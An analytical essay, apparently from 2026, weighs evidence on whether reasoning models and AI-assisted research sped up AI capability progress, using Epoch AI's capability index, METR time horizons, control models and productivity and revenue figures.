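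### Work with tools and work that is hard to check

A task that requires tools can still have a clear right answer. Finding the cheapest apartment on a copy of a booking site takes many clicks, but a program can easily check the result. Barber and Denain found that labs were moving quickly into office work of this kind, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. The labs were also making coding tasks more like a programmer's job by including project-tracking software as well as code.

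MirrorCode, an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take weeks. Progress is uneven, even where programs can check the work. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's index for mathematics, with 170, but scores 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Slides made from a short brief have no answer key, and even code that passes its tests may be badly designed. Labs can have a language model grade such work against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but this leads to the same problem DeepSeek had when it trained R1 against a learned reward. When good attempts are easy to produce but reliable graders aren't, some developers use supervised fine-tuning on the good attempts instead.

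Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web, was an early sign that the method could work outside mathematics and code. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out that it runs on a specially tuned version of o3. The interviews from 2026 show where labs are spending money, but not how much better their models have become at work that is hard to check, and there are few good public measurements of that progress.

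Developers also can't count on training in mathematics to improve a model's other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. If this holds for larger models, labs will have to build tasks for each new kind of work, which would make the supply of tasks even more important.

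### The 2025 slowdown forecast

Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that the growth of reasoning compute would have to slow by about 2026. The prediction follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and xAI's chart suggests that the limit arrived on time or early. Confirming this directly would require compute figures that the leading labs don't publish.

The suggestion that progress might then slow has less support so far. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. The overall trend could hide a slowdown in the last few months of the period, but nothing in the result suggests one.

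The May 2025 analysis had allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed. Even at the slower rate, compute for reasoning training would quadruple each year. Ord had also expected one more jump after GPT-5, so strong models in 2026 don't contradict him. His view would be hard to defend if models kept improving quickly for several more years without a matching rise in training budgets or tokens per answer.

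## Did reasoning models change the pace of progress?

A new training method can raise the capability of every later model by a fixed amount, after which progress continues at its old pace. It can also make each year's improvement larger from then on. Or it can speed up progress temporarily, as developers scale up the method quickly for a few years until going further costs too much. Ord expects something like this temporary speed-up from reinforcement learning.

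In this invented example, the best model's score on some scale has been rising by 8 points a year and stands at 116 when a new method arrives.

| Years later | No new method | Jump of 8 points, then 8 a year | 16 points a year for two years, then 8 | 16 points a year from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 2 | 132 | 140 | 148 | 148 |
| 3 | 140 | 148 | 156 | 164 |

After one year the last three columns are identical. Recognizing the jump takes two years of data, and telling the temporary speed-up from the lasting one takes three. Real data are harder to interpret because scores are noisy and developers adopt a method at different times, which can make a jump look like a steeper slope for a while. Models that don't use the method are especially useful because they show where the old trend was heading. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so public data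 on reasoning models cover only a little over two years.

### One scale for many benchmarks

An easy test stops separating models once they all get nearly everything right, and a hard one can't separate models that all get nearly everything wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining more than fifty benchmarks into one scale, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It borrows item response theory from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

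$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

P is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the same S-shaped function that InstructGPT's reward model used.

The same reasoning works for whole benchmarks. Suppose a is 1 throughout. A score of 50% means ability equals difficulty, and 88% means ability is 2 units above difficulty. Model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, so the medium test is 2 units harder. Model B scores 88% on the medium test, so it is 2 units above A, and it scores 50% on a hard test. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%, so it is 2 units above B and 4 above A, even though A and C took no test in common.

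Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. All but the last two scores below come from the edition of the index published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | Score | Epoch AI's uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
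| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7 to 139.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not given |

Epoch AI published the Astra figure in September (another of its pages gives 167), and the website Globaia took the last figure from the November edition. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, so old scores change. By November, GPT-4's score had fallen to about 122.

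### A bend five months too early

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, which is 90% faster. The speedup began five months before o1-preview came out, which makes it harder to attribute to reasoning models.

Part of the mismatch may arise because people usually fit such trends with two straight lines that have to meet. If scores jump when a method arrives and then climb faster, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one before the jump. For example, if scores jumped 3 points in September 2024 and the slope rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the lines would meet 3/7 of a year earlier, in April.

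Some of the acceleration may have come before o1. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and neither model had reasoning training. The early data are too imprecise to confirm this, since GPT-4's range is 18 points wide, equal to more than two years of progress at the old pace. The refit also raised the estimated gain over the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from about 4 points in the older edition to about 8 in the November edition. If the pace before reasoning models was higher than Epoch AI first estimated, the acceleration was smaller.

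Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis avoids the problem of the meeting point by fitting a separate line to reasoning models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply, so on these measures progress both jumped and sped up. However, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

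### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits

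$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.4. The curve then predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

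A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The measured pace depends on where the trend line begins. The first and last rows below come from METR's January 2026 update. The middle row comes from Poleg, who tracks METR's published results and used a later file.

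| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The last figure covers the shortest period, so a few models can change it a lot. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. Offsetting a 20% cut takes a 1.25-fold rise, which is about six weeks of growth at a doubling time of 129 days, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

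Epoch AI estimates that progress in this series accelerated by 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, that date makes much more sense than April. However, METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the longest horizon reached about 17 hours in spring 2026, so the series stops being useful at that point.

The two measures also confirm each other less firmly than they seem to. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modeling assumptions. It adds that benchmarks aren't independent of the models they test, so one measurement flaw could produce an apparent acceleration in both series.

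### GPT-4.5 as a control

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 that April, both without reasoning training. They scored 137.2 and 137.4 on the ECI. Extending the old trend of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 135.5 for February 2025, so non-reasoning models were roughly on or slightly above that trend. The reasoning model o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1 and scored 9 points higher, more than a year's progress at the old pace.

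The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. GPT-4.5's extra pretraining compute should have helped it, but OpenAI was putting much of its effort into reasoning models by then. The ECI also doesn't adjust for how much compute a model uses when answering. Epoch AI's table lists o1, o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning settings, so part of their lead comes from this test-time compute.

After early 2025, it is hard to find a clean control, meaning a chat model that did not learn from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, nominally an ordinary chat model, had learned partly from an early version of R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct scored 145.3 in September 2025, well above GPT-4.5. Ordinary methods may have improved quickly, but such models may also have been learning from reasoning models.

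Measurements of pretraining progress could supply a better control. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), reports that OpenAI has published the improvement over time in its pretraining perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and has asked other developers to do the same. With such figures, researchers could separate progress in pretraining from progress in everything that follows it.

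### No such record for instruction tuning

Nobody can run the same test on instruction tuning because Epoch AI's series has almost no data from before it. The series begins in December 2021, after OpenAI had begun customer trials of instruction-tuned models and Google had published FLAN. Epoch AI also advises caution with any score from before 2023. InstructGPT's score is 104.6, but its range of 80 to 112 spans four years of progress at 8 points a year.

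Even with better data, the index probably wouldn't capture most of the effect of instruction tuning. PaLM, a base model, scored 114.6, ten points above InstructGPT, and many benchmark prompts included worked examples that already gave base models much of the benefit of instruction tuning. The growth in ChatGPT's users reflects a change in usefulness, but it can't be placed on the index's scale.

### Compute, data and the choice of tests

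Total training compute is a weak explanation for the acceleration of 2024, because it had already been growing at a steady four- to fivefold a year for several years.

Reinforcement learning compute, however, grew much faster, from a tiny base. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that this could have caused a temporary acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, takes a similar view. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute. Two years at the faster rate would multiply horizons by 100 instead of 9. They would then be about 11 times as long as under the old trend, and that lead would remain after growth slowed.

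This explanation is largely compatible with one based on reasoning training, because developers improved reasoning models by expanding reinforcement learning. It matters for predicting future progress, because a jump from a method that needed little compute, followed by a fast but limited expansion, would fit the data up to 2025 about as well as a lasting change in the rate of progress.

The effect of better data is harder to separate out, because developers rarely publish enough about their data to measure it and because the problems they collect for reasoning training are themselves new data.

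Developers also choose training problems with certain kinds of test in mind. Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. In WeirdML, a model must solve unusual machine learning tasks with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions, while its other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is what one would expect if reasoning training had sped up progress mainly on the tasks developers trained for.

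### AI help and a possible second acceleration

AI tools now do much of the programming at AI companies, but their use can't explain the 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index. Popst doubts that these tools sped up any lab researcher before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at least 18 months after the bend.

Reasoning models are a much better candidate for explaining the speed-up since October 2025. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a 1.9-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It rules out faster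 growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers.

These numbers are uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, calling it proprietary. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes one skeptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Adding other companies' models to the data lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR considers that figure closer to the truth if Anthropic was merely catching up in 2025, but too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

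Analysts disagree about whether recent progress reflects a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's large model from spring 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, had suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the jump, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. METR's view deserves more weight because METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and the outside analyst did not. But Globaia cites three writers who argue that a one-time jump still fits METR's data as well as a process in which each gain speeds up the next.

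Released models provide little evidence on this question so far. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year, the same pace as since April 2024. Including Claude Fable 5.2 raises the rate to about 19 points a year, but that increase depends on a single model.

If AI help did speed up Anthropic's research, reasoning training probably contributed indirectly by improving the programming ability that researchers now rely on, though nobody has measured the size of this contribution.

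### Smaller gains in real work

Benchmarks overstate how much useful work models can do, and METR acknowledges that this is true of its own tasks. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that grades the result. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different task lengths, so a model can be far less useful in a real job than its time horizon suggests and still be improving just as fast.

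Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes even the similar trend. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in that work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. At 80% success, the task length inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. The shorter task lengths are unsurprising because METR's tasks are so clean. The slower growth matters more, but the data for it cover only four months. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

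People's estimates of their own productivity are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, with reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. The tools in that trial are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

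Counting lines of code can overstate how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Readers of a post by Kwa, who works at METR and was giving his own opinion, discussed how the rest of the job limits the benefit. If a researcher spends half the day programming and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole day's work goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the day's work would go only twice as fast.

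A count of unusually demanding code changes provides a little more evidence. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI contributors to the programming tool Codex merged such changes on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

Revenue measures what customers will pay for, but it can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth rate rises.
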